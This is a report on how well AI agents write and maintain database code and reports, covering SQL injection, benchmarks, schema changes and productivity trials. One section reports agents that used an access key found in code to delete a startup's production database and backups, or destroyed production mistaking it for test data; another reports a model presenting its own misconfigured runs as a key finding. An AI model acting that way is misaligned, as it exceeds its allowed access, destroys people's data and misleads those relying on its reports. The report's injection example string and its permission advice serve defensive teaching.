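The question marks in the code are parameters. The program sends the query and the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command. To see why this matters, suppose customers get their own version of the page, and a fixed condition limits each customer to their own orders. An unsafe program joins the customer's input directly to the SQL:

```python
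sql = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7 AND status = '" + status + "'"
```

If the customer types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` as the status, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7 AND status = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

The last condition is always true, so the customer sees everyone's orders. This is SQL injection, an attack in which input that should be data becomes part of the command. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links 28,356 recorded vulnerabilities to this weakness. If the query used a parameter, the database would look for orders whose status is the text the customer typed, and find none.

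Ordinary SQL inside an Oracle procedure gets this protection automatically, because the compiler turns its variables into parameters. In dynamic SQL, developers have to add the parameters themselves, as Oracle's *Advantages of PL/SQL* explains.

Parameters can't protect the sort column. According to Huawei Cloud's *Executing Dynamic Non-Query Statements*, a parameter can stand for a value but not for a table name, a column name or a data type. If a developer writes `ORDER BY ?` and passes the word "total", SQLite sorts every row by that same word, so the rows come back in no particular order, without an error message.

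The program therefore has to insert the column name into the text, and it must accept only names from a list. In the example, `SORT_COLUMNS` is that list, and any other input causes an error. Without the list, an attacker could sort by a formula that depends on another table, such as the password table, and learn its contents piece by piece from the order of the rows. CIRCL's entries include one for ProcessMaker, business software that allowed SQL injection through its sort parameters.

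### How safely models write dynamic SQL

Early assistants often mishandled even the values in queries. *You still have to study* (2024) describes a test in which GitHub Copilot wrote a general function for running queries that could not accept parameters, then inserted users' input directly into the SQL.

Current models seem much better at handling user input safely in SQL queries. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares models' code with human answers on Stack Overflow. The models almost always used parameters, while a substantial fraction of the human answers concatenated user input into the query. Parameterized queries are common in public code and look much the same in every program, so they are close to boilerplate.

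Models can still copy unsafe patterns from surrounding code. One task in *A.S.E* (2025), a security benchmark based on whole repositories, involves a blog's search function that joins the search term directly to the SQL. Qwen3-235B used a parameterised query instead, but another model wrote a working search that was still open to injection. This is a single case, but it shows why tests on isolated snippets may make models' code look safer than it is.

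Broader measurements of AI-written code are less reassuring. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of samples failed security tests, and newer or larger models did no better. It also cites a study that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files in public GitHub repositories. These figures cover every kind of weakness, so they don't conflict with the good results for SQL parameters.

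There is little direct evidence on the harder part of dynamic SQL, which is choosing and restricting the names, and none of these results measures it separately. In an example from *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?* (2023), a security scanner flagged a query that inserted a table name into its text. GPT-4 recommended parameters, the standard remedy, which doesn't work for table names. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models probably know this rule. But a list of allowed names depends on the particular program, so a model can't copy it from public code as it can the question mark that stands for a parameter. It is reasonable to expect more mistakes with names than with values, though nobody has shown how many more.

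A reviewer can focus on the few places where a program adds text to a query and check where that text comes from. A test that sends `x' OR 'a' = 'a` through every input, including the sort column, takes little time to write and can run on every change.

### Procedures stored in the database

A stored procedure is a program kept inside the database, written in an extension of SQL that adds variables, branches and loops. Oracle's version is PL/SQL. The shop might have a procedure that cancels an order, returns its items to stock and takes back the loyalty points. Stored procedures often contain dynamic SQL. They also change data, so a check has to compare the tables afterwards as well as the output.

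Developers have fewer tools for procedural SQL than for other code. Gupta and Ramachandra's *Procedural Extensions of SQL* (2021) notes that support for versioning, debugging and unit testing is mostly missing or less sophisticated than it should be.

Benchmarks for stored procedures are also recent. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions PLSQLBench, released in August, which tests Oracle procedures by running them. *ProcArena* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models on 3,998 tasks in PostgreSQL and Oracle. On average, a reference procedure has 39 lines and changes about five tables. The researchers score an answer by installing it in a fresh copy of the database, calling it about six times, and checking that both the output and the final data match those of the reference procedure.

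In the direct version of the benchmark, the model receives complete requirements and submits one answer without running it. In the interactive version, the requirements have gaps and contradictions, such as a threshold of 90 in one place and 80 in another. The model can question a simulated user, look at the data and try out its code before submitting. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in both versions:

| Kind of task | Direct | Interactive |
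|---|---|---|
| Writing a new procedure | 59.8% | 48.1% |
| Changing an existing one | 66.2% | 73.5% |
| All tasks | 62.2% | 57.8% |

For changes to existing code, access to the database more than made up for the vaguer requirements, because the old procedure already contained much of the missing information. For new procedures, the models had no earlier version to draw on. The hardest tasks required combining several existing procedures into one workflow, and no model completed more than half of them.

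Most failures produced no error message. In the interactive version, at most 2.9% of all tasks failed with a run-time error, while 25.5% to 46.6%, depending on the model, ended with a wrong branch or loop, or with wrong data in the tables. In the shop's cancellation procedure, such a fault might return an item to stock twice when a customer cancels an order that staff have already cancelled, leaving the stock count wrong from then on.

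These scores are only a rough guide to current performance, because stronger models have come out since and the direct version doesn't allow the testing that an agent would normally do. Some reference procedures may also be wrong, as many reference queries in BIRD were, because language models made the tasks harder by adding business rules one at a time and helped check that each description matched its reference procedure. ProcArena has no separate score for dynamic SQL, but if the best models fail on more than a third of procedures with complete requirements, they are unlikely to do better on procedures that also assemble their own SQL.

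Moving existing procedures to another database is easier to check. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) describes an agent that translates Oracle procedures for PostgreSQL. The researchers ran the translations and compared the results with Oracle's output. A translation also counted as correct if it failed with exactly the error that Oracle raised. They also tested a "do-nothing" agent that made no changes. This is a useful precaution for any migration, because some code may pass without translation, and more will pass if the test is weak.

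### Changing a schema without losing data

Database upkeep includes changing the schema, keeping queries fast and diagnosing faults. An agent can try out much of this work on a copy of the database. Depending on the task, it may also be able to use the copy to check whether its work is correct.

Testing on a copy of the data works well for many schema changes. Suppose a shop wants to split its address column into street, postcode and city. An agent can add the three columns to a copy, fill them from the old one, then rejoin the parts and compare them with the original. If 299,400 of 300,000 addresses match, a person needs to look at only the other 600. A match shows that no text was lost, but not that each part is in the right column. A postcode stored in the city column could still produce the same address, so the agent also has to check that the values in the postcode column have the right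 format.

Testing on a copy also reveals one of the most damaging mistakes. If a developer renames a column from "phone" to "mobile", a tool that compares the old and new schemas may treat this as one column removed and another added. It then writes commands that delete the phone numbers and add an empty column. The empty column is easy to notice on the copy.

A database change that works on an idle copy can still cause problems in live use. Customers keep placing orders during the change, and a command that takes ten seconds on the copy may block the checkout for ten minutes if it has to wait for other work. A careful team therefore makes the change in stages. It adds the new columns, has the program write to both the old column and the new ones, copies the existing data, and switches the program to reading the new columns. It deletes the old column weeks later, once nothing uses it. The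 team can go back at any point before the deletion, so an agent can do most of the work with little risk, but a person should approve the deletion itself.

Published benchmarks offer little evidence on how often agents get schema changes right, so the case for delegating this work depends on the quality of these checks.

### Adding indexes and rewriting slow queries

An index is a sorted list that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. In a table of ten million orders, it can find one order by halving the list about 23 times. An ordinary index doesn't change which rows a query returns, so a bad one wastes time and space but can't produce a wrong total, and a developer can remove it later.

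A full-size copy of the database is a good way to test indexes if the agent measures writes as well as reads. The database updates every index whenever the shop adds an order, so ten new indexes could speed up the reports but slow down the checkout. Building an index can also block changes to a live table, so the agent should use the database's non-blocking method where there is one.

Rewriting a slow query is riskier because it can change the answer. *QUITE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a query that finds sales more than 30% above the average for their product. The original version calculates that average repeatedly and ran for more than 300 seconds. Calculating each product's average once and reusing it cut the time to about 21 seconds.

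QUITE uses several agents to make such rewrites. One agent studies how the database plans to run the query and proposes changes, and others write and review the new version. A separate program then tries to prove that the old and new queries always return the same result. If it can't, a language model compares them. If the model also can't determine in time whether they are equivalent, QUITE keeps the original query.

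The researchers tested QUITE with DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025. They stopped any query after 300 seconds, so the original averages are underestimates:

| Test set | Queries | Average time | Median time | Same result as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 63 | 69.8 → 25.6 s | 9.6 → 9.3 s | 100% |
| DSB | 156 | 32.6 → 5.9 s | 4.9 → 3.4 s | 96.8% |
| Calcite | 58 | 23.9 → 10.0 s | 2.6 → 1.2 s | 98.3% |

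The averages fell much more than the medians in the first two sets because most of the gain came from a few extremely slow queries. Only about a third of the queries became at least 10% faster. A team would do best to give an agent only its slowest queries.

Five of the 156 rewritten DSB queries returned a different result from the original, and without the checking step eleven did. The 100% for TPC-H means only that the results matched on the test data. As in text-to-SQL, a query can match on the test data and still be wrong.

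The test copy also has to be large enough, because a method that is fast for a thousand rows can be slow for a million. When QUITE's rewrites were tuned on a small database and run on one 30 times as large, they took a median of 25.0 seconds, compared with 20.6 for the original queries and 16.9 for rewrites tuned on the large database.

Timing alone can also mislead. In some ProcArena tasks, a model has to speed up a slow procedure. Most answers were at least about as fast as the reference, but one by GPT-5.4 Mini performed 516 times as many database operations in almost the same time. The test tables were so small that the extra operations added little time. Zhang and colleagues therefore count operations as well as seconds, and a team that can't test on a full-size copy of its database should also count both.

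### Diagnosing faults

An idle copy is least useful for diagnosing problems in a live system. Suppose the checkout freezes every Monday at nine because a manager's report locks the stock table. The checkout won't freeze on a copy with no customers and no report running. To reproduce the freeze, the shop would have to record all of Monday morning's activity and replay it on the copy, which takes much more work than restoring a backup.

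An agent can use a reproducible fault as a test. In ProcArena's repair tasks, the model gets a faulty procedure and a report of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 67.5% of the procedures without access to the database and 75.5% with it, even though the reports were less complete when it had access. These were faults in code, so the result is little evidence of how well models handle locks, full disks or overloaded machines.

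For those, an agent can still read the logs and suggest causes much faster than a person. A suggestion is often easy to check, for example by moving the report to Sunday, but one quiet Monday isn't proof because the checkout may have been quiet for another reason. The agent needs only read access for this work, and it should not restart or delete anything to test a theory.

### Agents that deleted live databases

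In April 2026, an agent in the Cursor editor, running on a Claude Opus model, deleted the startup PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers use. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code and used it to delete the database and its backups. According to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, the deletion took nine seconds, which left nobody time to intervene.

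At least three safeguards were missing. The agent could read a key it didn't need for its task, the key let it delete live data without a person's approval, and it could also access the backups.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data. A test database is a good place for an agent to make mistakes only if the agent has no password for the production database.

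These are individual stories, and nobody knows how many upkeep jobs agents complete for each one that ends this way. Better models may make such mistakes less often, but permissions work even when the model is wrong. In PostgreSQL, these commands create an account that can read the shop's orders and little else:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO agent;
```

If the agent then tries to delete the table, the database rejects the command. An instruction such as "never touch production" doesn't guarantee this, because the model may misinterpret it or, as in July, fail to detect that it is connected to production. For a schema change, the agent can write and test the commands on a copy, and a person or a separate deployment program can run them on the live database.

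Backups limit the damage if the other safeguards fail. They should be in an account that the agent can't reach, and somebody should practise restoring them. Restoring from a nightly backup can still lose up to a day's orders, so a busy shop also needs a continuous record of changes. Suppose one upkeep job in 10,000 ends with a deleted database. The risk adds an average of 12 minutes to every job if recovery takes 2,000 hours of work, but less than two seconds if the shop can restore everything in four hours.

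## Ad hoc reporting from business data

An ad hoc report is a one-off answer from data to a question nobody planned for, such as "how many active customers did we have last quarter?" Writing the SQL is often easier than deciding what the question means, which the person who asked may not have thought about. A wrong figure in the report can mislead managers for months before anyone notices.

### Three correct answers to one question

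Suppose the online shop's manager asks this question in December 2026. The last complete quarter ran from July to September, but "active" has at least three reasonable meanings, and each needs a different query:

```sql
-- A: ordered during the quarter
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01';

-- B: ordered in the twelve months up to the end of the quarter
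SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2025-10-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01';

-- C: logged in during the quarter
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM logins
WHERE login_time >= '2026-07-01' AND login_time < '2026-10-01';
```

The table shows what the queries might return, along with the figures for the quarter before:

| Meaning of "active" | April–June | July–September | Change |
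|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordered during the quarter | 13,000 | 12,000 | −8% |
| B: ordered in the past twelve months | 29,000 | 30,000 | +3% |
| C: logged in during the quarter | 18,000 | 19,000 | +6% |

Each query is correct for its own definition. The sales team might want A, somebody planning a mailing might want B, and the people who run the website might want C. Whether the number went up or down also depends on the definition. The shop sells a lot of garden products, so fewer people order in summer than in spring, and A falls. B always covers a full year, so the season has little effect on it. A manager who receives A without an explanation could conclude that the shop is losing customers.

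The other words are also ambiguous. A "customer" could be an account or a person, and some people have two accounts. "Last quarter" could follow the calendar or the shop's financial year. If an agent has an 80% chance of correctly guessing what the manager meant by each of the three terms, and the guesses are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time.

### Why the reader can't see the mistake

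The manager sees a line such as "Active customers: 30,000" without the definition the agent used, and may not be able to read the query. A reviewer who can read it could catch a join that counts orders twice by comparing the query with the question. But the reviewer won't find a fault in query B, because it correctly answers the question as the manager worded it.

The manager also has little to compare the figure with. Nobody planned for the question, so there may be no earlier answer. If the shop had only 40,000 accounts, the manager would reject 300,000 but would probably accept 12,000 or 19,000, and perhaps 30,000. In the delegation formula, this means a large share of failures goes unnoticed, so even a high success rate may not be enough.

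With little extra work, the agent can partly guard against misread requests by putting the definition next to the number, as in "12,000 customers placed at least one order between 1 July and 30 September." A manager who can't read SQL can still see if this isn't what they meant.

### Clear questions about messy data

Even a question with one clear meaning can be hard to answer from a company's data. Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building data agents, which answer questions by querying databases and running code. They found four common difficulties. The data may be in several databases, the same customer's number may have a different format in each, some facts may exist only in free text, and the calculation may require specialist knowledge.

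Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark, first published in March 2026, around these difficulties. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets in four database systems. They started with public data and made it messy on purpose. For example, they removed the column that gave a book's language and mentioned the language in a sentence instead. They wrote some contract amounts as "1.5M" and others in words. They also reworded ambiguous questions until the intended answer was clear, so the benchmark doesn't test how agents handle ambiguous terms like "active customers".

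A later revision of the study has results for three agents, all using models from the first half of 2026. Each agent attempted every question five times. The table shows five of the datasets and the average over all 17. The last row gives each agent's total cost divided by its 520 attempts.

| Dataset | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock indices | 100% | 93% | 80% |
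| Book reviews | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| US government contracts | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Software vulnerabilities | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Patents | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 17 datasets | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.93 | $0.57 | $1.36 |

The average of 57% is a poor guide to performance on any particular database, because the same agent was almost always right about some datasets and almost always wrong about others. Repeating a question doesn't help much, since the best agent failed all five attempts on 30% of the questions. A company that wants to know how well an agent handles its data should test it on about twenty questions whose answers the company already knows.

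Agents usually found the right data. Of the wrong answers, 57% came from a faulty implementation, 31% from a plan that could not have worked and only 11% from the wrong choice of data. GPT-5 assigned these causes, and a person who checked 30 cases fully agreed with its classification in only 20. When GPT-5.4 repeated the analysis, it split the errors almost evenly between implementation and planning. Choosing the wrong data was a much less common cause in both analyses.

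One faulty plan calculated the average rating of books from the same decade by averaging each book's reviews and then averaging the results. Suppose one book has a single review of 5 stars and another has 99 reviews that average 3 stars. The agent's method gives 4.0, but the average of all 100 reviews is (5 + 99 × 3)/100 = 3.02. One faulty implementation searched patient records for the word "MALE", which also matched "FEMALE". Both mistakes produce a believable number and no error message.

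An agent can also fail to notice problems in the data that it hasn't been told about. In the government contracts dataset, Ma and colleagues had corrupted the contract numbers that link two tables, for example by replacing some zeros with the letter O. When given a hint about this, Gemini 3.1 Pro used an average of 49 tool calls per attempt to deal with the corrupted numbers. Without the hint, it used an average of 23, never discovered the problem and returned a wrong answer. An agent may therefore finish quickly because the question was easy or because it missed the difficult part.

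The benchmark's data is probably more damaged than the data in a well-kept company database, which makes the benchmark harder than some real work. But the scoring was lenient, because an answer passed if it contained the correct result, even alongside incorrect statements.

### Rules that only the company knows

Databases often don't record what a business term means. For example, a shop's accounts department might count a sale on the day the parcel leaves the warehouse and leave out orders from the shop's own staff. A model can't have learned such rules from public data.

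*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models handle rules of this kind. The benchmark has 1,066 examples based on real users' questions in five areas of business, including finance and human resources. About 96% of the examples require knowledge that is in neither the question nor the schema. Experts wrote a reference query for each question and identified the business rules it depends on. They also put these rules, along with other material about the business, into a document of roughly 4,000 tokens.

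The best of eight systems was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It answered 6.8% of the questions correctly from the question and schema alone, 15.9% with the long document, and 21.4% with only the relevant rules. Liao and colleagues also compared it with human experts on a sample of 212 questions:

| Information provided | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6% | 33% |
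| The same plus the long document | 15% | 46% |
| The same plus the relevant rules | 20% | 84% |

Experts who knew how to write the SQL still got two thirds of the answers wrong without the rules, because the questions alone often didn't contain enough information. They also had trouble finding the right rules in the document, even though it was only about as long as a magazine article. A short list of definitions helped them far more than a handbook containing the same definitions.

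The agent gained much less from the rules, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of its failures. It also had to turn the rules into long queries. On roughly the longest third of the queries, no system got more than about 10% right, even with the relevant rules. The best score on the shortest ones was 35%, which still seems low for simple queries. Part of the remaining gap may come from the models lacking the experts' conventions, such as which columns to include in an answer. Newer models would probably score higher, but in mid-2026 the results clearly still needed checking.

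### Reports with many connected questions

Managers often want a whole report instead of one number, and the parts of a report depend on one another. If the shop's agent sorts customers into the wrong groups on page one, every later comparison between those groups will be wrong too.

In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measure how far such errors spread. They invented three companies and decided the facts about each one, such as which products had defects and what each kind of customer liked. They then generated sales tables, reviews, images and documents from those facts, so they knew the right answers. The agent must answer about 19 questions per company in one report. Three language models grade each answer at 0, 1, 2 or 5 points.

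The benchmark was published in May 2026, and a revision from the autumn has results for newer models. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol in an agent made by the data company Snowflake, earned 82% of the available points. The points it lost in an average report were equivalent to three or four completely wrong answers. The system did best on a clothing brand's reviews, with 97%, and worst on a travel agency's advertising images, with 70%. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, and all the systems used its database.

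Misreading what the questions required accounted for 51.5% of the lost points. The agents had access to commands that use a language model to read the text or images in each row, for example to work out which product a review is about. Using these commands badly or avoiding them accounted for another 36.3%. When agents used them properly, the results were rarely wrong, and such errors accounted for only 2.5%.

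About 29% of the lost points came from the agent reusing a result from another question. Sometimes the earlier result was wrong, and sometimes it was right but didn't apply to the new question. For example, the agent might correctly count the shop's customers who had ordered, then mistakenly use that count to work out how many people visited the website.

A report cost $10 to $22 on average, depending on the system, which is little compared with the cost of a person's time to check 19 answers. Reviewers should therefore use the results on reuse to plan the check, starting with the figures that several later answers depend on.

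### When the numbers are right and the conclusion is wrong

A report usually has to explain its figures as well as present them. One travel agency question in AvalancheBench is whether polished advertising photos get more clicks than natural-looking ones. A query for the average click rate of each type returns the correct rates, and the rate for polished photos is higher. But the agency used polished photos more often for popular subjects such as festivals. When an agent compares only photos of the same subject, the gap shrinks from 8.35% to 3.88%. Kłeczek and colleagues had built the data so that photo style had no direct effect on clicks. A manager who paid for more polished photos because of the first comparison would be wasting money.

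An agent can also mistake its own error for a discovery. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from October, when Epoch AI tested models on its own work. GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a small experiment on other models, set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

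The same thing could happen with the shop's sales. If the orders from two days in September failed to load, sales for the quarter would look about 2% lower, and an agent might report that demand had weakened, in the same words it would use for a real decline.

The Epoch trial covered 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports, interactive data tools and graphic design. According to Epoch AI, each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, received about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees' work. Hong and colleagues say that work of this quality from a person would have been rejected or sent back for changes.

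The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That success rate is good enough because somebody can recognise a bad chart at a glance and ask for another. When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style from examples, the same model put too much information in it.

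In the follow-up, dated 17 November in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Little of the work in these trials resembles querying a company's sales database, so they are better evidence of how well the models write a report's explanation than of how accurately they produce its figures.

### Asking before answering

The most direct remedy for an ambiguous question is to ask the user what it means. In the earlier calculation, three guesses, each 80% likely to be right, produced the intended report 51% of the time. Clarifying one of them raises this to 64%, and clarifying all three removes the problem. But the agent has to recognise that a word is ambiguous, ask about it and use the answer.

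Liu and colleagues at Oracle measured these abilities in November 2026, but the agents had to build a text-to-SQL system for a customer, a much larger job than writing a report. They based the test on a real project in which one engineer had spent four months building such a system. They listed 17 requirements from that project, on matters such as accuracy, speed and access to data, along with six decisions that the customer had left open. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the customer, starting with a vague request and answering the agent's questions from the list.

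On average, the 15 models discovered and correctly recorded 60% of the requirements that the opening request had left out. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 81.7%, and the open-weight models scored between 42% and 49%. These figures are approximate because a language model scored the results, and human checkers agreed with about 71% of its decisions on what the agents had recorded.

Models that found fewer than half of the requirements asked too little, with questions in only two to four turns of the conversation. But asking more did not always uncover more requirements. Claude Opus 5 needed an average of nine turns to find about as many as Opus 5.5 found in five or six.

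A more detailed opening request did not reliably help either. The Claude models uncovered 71% of the requirements missing from every version of the request when the opening was vaguest, but only 54% when it was most detailed. The models may ask fewer questions when a long request looks complete. A manager who writes a careful paragraph about active customers should still tell the agent to ask about anything unclear.

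The agents also omitted 21% of the facts the customer gave them from the final list of requirements. In one run, Grok 4.7 found 82% of the requirements but left out the limits on response time, which were essential to the project. Anyone who requests a report should check its definitions, even if they remember answering the agent's questions.

Sometimes the customer doesn't know the answer. In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol asked when to start and stop measuring response time. The real customer had never decided this, so the agent recorded it as an open question. If the shop's manager hasn't decided what counts as an "active" customer, a good way to handle the question is to show how the definition changes the result: "12,000 customers ordered during the quarter and 30,000 during the past year. Which figure do you need?" The manager may find it much easier to choose between two results than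 to define "active" from scratch.

Liu and colleagues also had agents build the system once the requirements were known. Only two of eight runs met all three targets, for accuracy on the Spider benchmark, valid SQL for the customer's real questions, and speed. Both of the resulting systems were less accurate than the one the human engineer had built. The system from another run scored 76% on Spider, above the target of 60%, but 13 of the 100 queries it wrote for the customer's questions were not valid SQL, and the limit was ten. Good questions at the start therefore do not guarantee a good result, at least in a project that includes training and deploying a model.

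### Agreed definitions in a semantic layer

If every report begins with the same question about active customers, the company should answer it once and store the answer. A semantic layer does this. It sits between the database and the people or agents who query it, and it holds the company's agreed definitions in a form that software can turn into SQL. The shop's entry might look like this:

```yaml
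active_customers:
  description: Customers who placed at least one order in the period
  table: orders
  calculation: COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
  date_column: order_date
  owner: sales department
```

An agent that needs the figure requests `active_customers` for July to September, and the semantic layer builds query A. The agent no longer decides what "active" means or writes the calculation, though it can still choose the wrong metric or dates. The semantic layer can also define how tables join, which prevents some of the errors from repeated rows.

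None of these benchmarks compares agents with and without a semantic layer. The nearest evidence is from EntSQL, where supplying the relevant rules raised the best system's accuracy from 6.8% to 21.4%. This gain could overstate the benefit of a semantic layer, because experts had selected the right rules for each question, whereas an agent using a semantic layer has to find the right metric among hundreds. It could also understate the benefit, because the agents in EntSQL received the rules in words and then often failed to write the query, and a semantic layer would also have supplied the calculation.

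Extra information helped much less in the Data Agent Benchmark. When Ma and colleagues removed the hints about damaged data and special definitions, or removed the database descriptions as well, no agent's average score changed by more than five percentage points. This is probably because much of the specialist knowledge the benchmark requires is public, such as how to calculate the volatility of a share price, so the models already had it. Models can learn a company's own rules only from the information they are given.

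Hints sometimes made an answer worse. In one case, an agent had the right result but then read a hint about damaged customer numbers that applied only to other questions. The hint led it to reject that result and give a wrong one. A semantic layer should therefore state where each definition applies. If the sales and marketing teams need different figures, two metrics called `customers_ordered_in_quarter` and `customers_ordered_in_year` are safer than one called `active_customers` with a note about exceptions.

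The main limitation of a semantic layer is that it covers only what somebody has already defined, and nobody plans for ad hoc questions. If the manager asks how many active customers have bought a hose but never a tap connector, the agent can take the definition of an active customer from the semantic layer but has to write the rest of the query itself. The report should show which part the agent wrote, so that a reviewer knows where to look. If a stored definition is wrong, every report that uses it will be wrong in the same way, so each definition needs an owner who checks it when the business changes.

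### Checking against known totals

Reconciliation means comparing a new figure with one the company already trusts, such as checking whether sales by country add up to the total in the accounts. A mismatch may come from a faulty join, missing data or a different treatment of tax and returns.

Small gaps in the data can be hard to see in a total, so it helps to compare smaller units too. If two of the quarter's 92 days were missing, the total number of orders would fall by only about 2%, but a count of orders per day would show two zeros. An agent can run this check before explaining why sales fell.

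Reconciliation can also reveal which definition someone meant. Suppose the last report to the shop's board gave 13,000 active customers for April to June, without saying how they were counted. The agent runs all three queries for that quarter and gets 13,000, 29,000 and 18,000. Only query A matches, so the board has been using that definition, and the agent should use it for the new quarter too. It should test a second quarter in case the match was a coincidence, and allow for small differences, since staff may have corrected some orders after the earlier report.

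These benchmarks don't measure how many errors reconciliation catches, and reconciliation works only where a trusted figure exists. One seldom exists for questions such as "why are my sales going down?", which Ma and colleagues left out of their benchmark because such questions have no single stable answer. An agent can still do much of the analysis by breaking down the fall in sales by product, country and week, and each of those figures can be checked against the accounts. Somebody who knows the business should then judge whether the cause is a late spring, a new competitor or a broken checkout page, because that depends partly on facts outside the database.

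## What developers and firms gain

An AI coding assistant can save time on a task, increase the amount of code a developer writes, or increase the amount of working software that reaches customers. A large gain in one can come with almost no gain in the next. Similarly, an agent might analyse an online shop's falling sales in ten minutes instead of three hours, but if the manager then waits two days for somebody who can judge the cause, the shop gets its answer only slightly sooner.

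If agents let a firm's developers write a feature in one day instead of two, the developers could write twice as many features, write the same number and work fewer hours, or build things nobody would have asked for. Even if they write twice as many useful features, customers get none of them until somebody reviews, merges and deploys the code.

### Time saved on a task

The most direct test of time saved is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on a task. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%.

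The tools in that trial are long out of date, and the result was imprecise. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeats of the trial could plausibly find anything from a 55% drop in task time to a 193% rise.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

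| Trial | Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't show that AI saved time. METR thinks AI probably did save time, and more than these estimates suggest, because of who took part and what they worked on. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to join.

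Leaving out even a small share of the work can make the estimated saving much too low. Suppose the new developers held back a fifth of their work, measured by the time it would take by hand, and AI would have halved the time for that fifth. Their overall saving would then be about 13% instead of 4%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody timed the missing tasks.

The measurements had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

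A reanalysis of METR's published data estimates that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted beforehand that it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The reanalysis gives no margin of error, but the difference suggests that developers can partly predict where AI helps, even though they overestimate how much.

### Reported gains and gains in value

Surveys produce much larger figures than trials. METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt gains this large. Developers in its first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they had just finished, and imagining a whole job without AI is probably harder than imagining a single task without it.

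METR's survey distinguished speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, which is what the worker, the team or its leaders would find valuable. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

For example, a developer at the shop might use an agent to build a dashboard of stock levels in two hours instead of the 20 it would have taken by hand. The developer could accurately report a tenfold speedup, but nobody at the shop would have paid for 20 hours of work on a dashboard. If the dashboard is worth about as much as four hours of the developer's usual work, the gain in value is only twofold, and if nobody looks at it, there is no gain.

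Trials have this problem too. Limiting them to tasks people did before AI leaves out the useful things people would now attempt. But if participants can choose new tasks, researchers can count an 18-hour saving for a dashboard that no one would have built without AI.

### A better model on one task and in daily work

Giving everyone the same task prevents people's choice of tasks from skewing the comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that used this design. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

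The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps over using no AI. It also covered only one piece of research code, where success can be measured by timing, which suits agents. Still, 1.8 is a large difference between models released four months apart.

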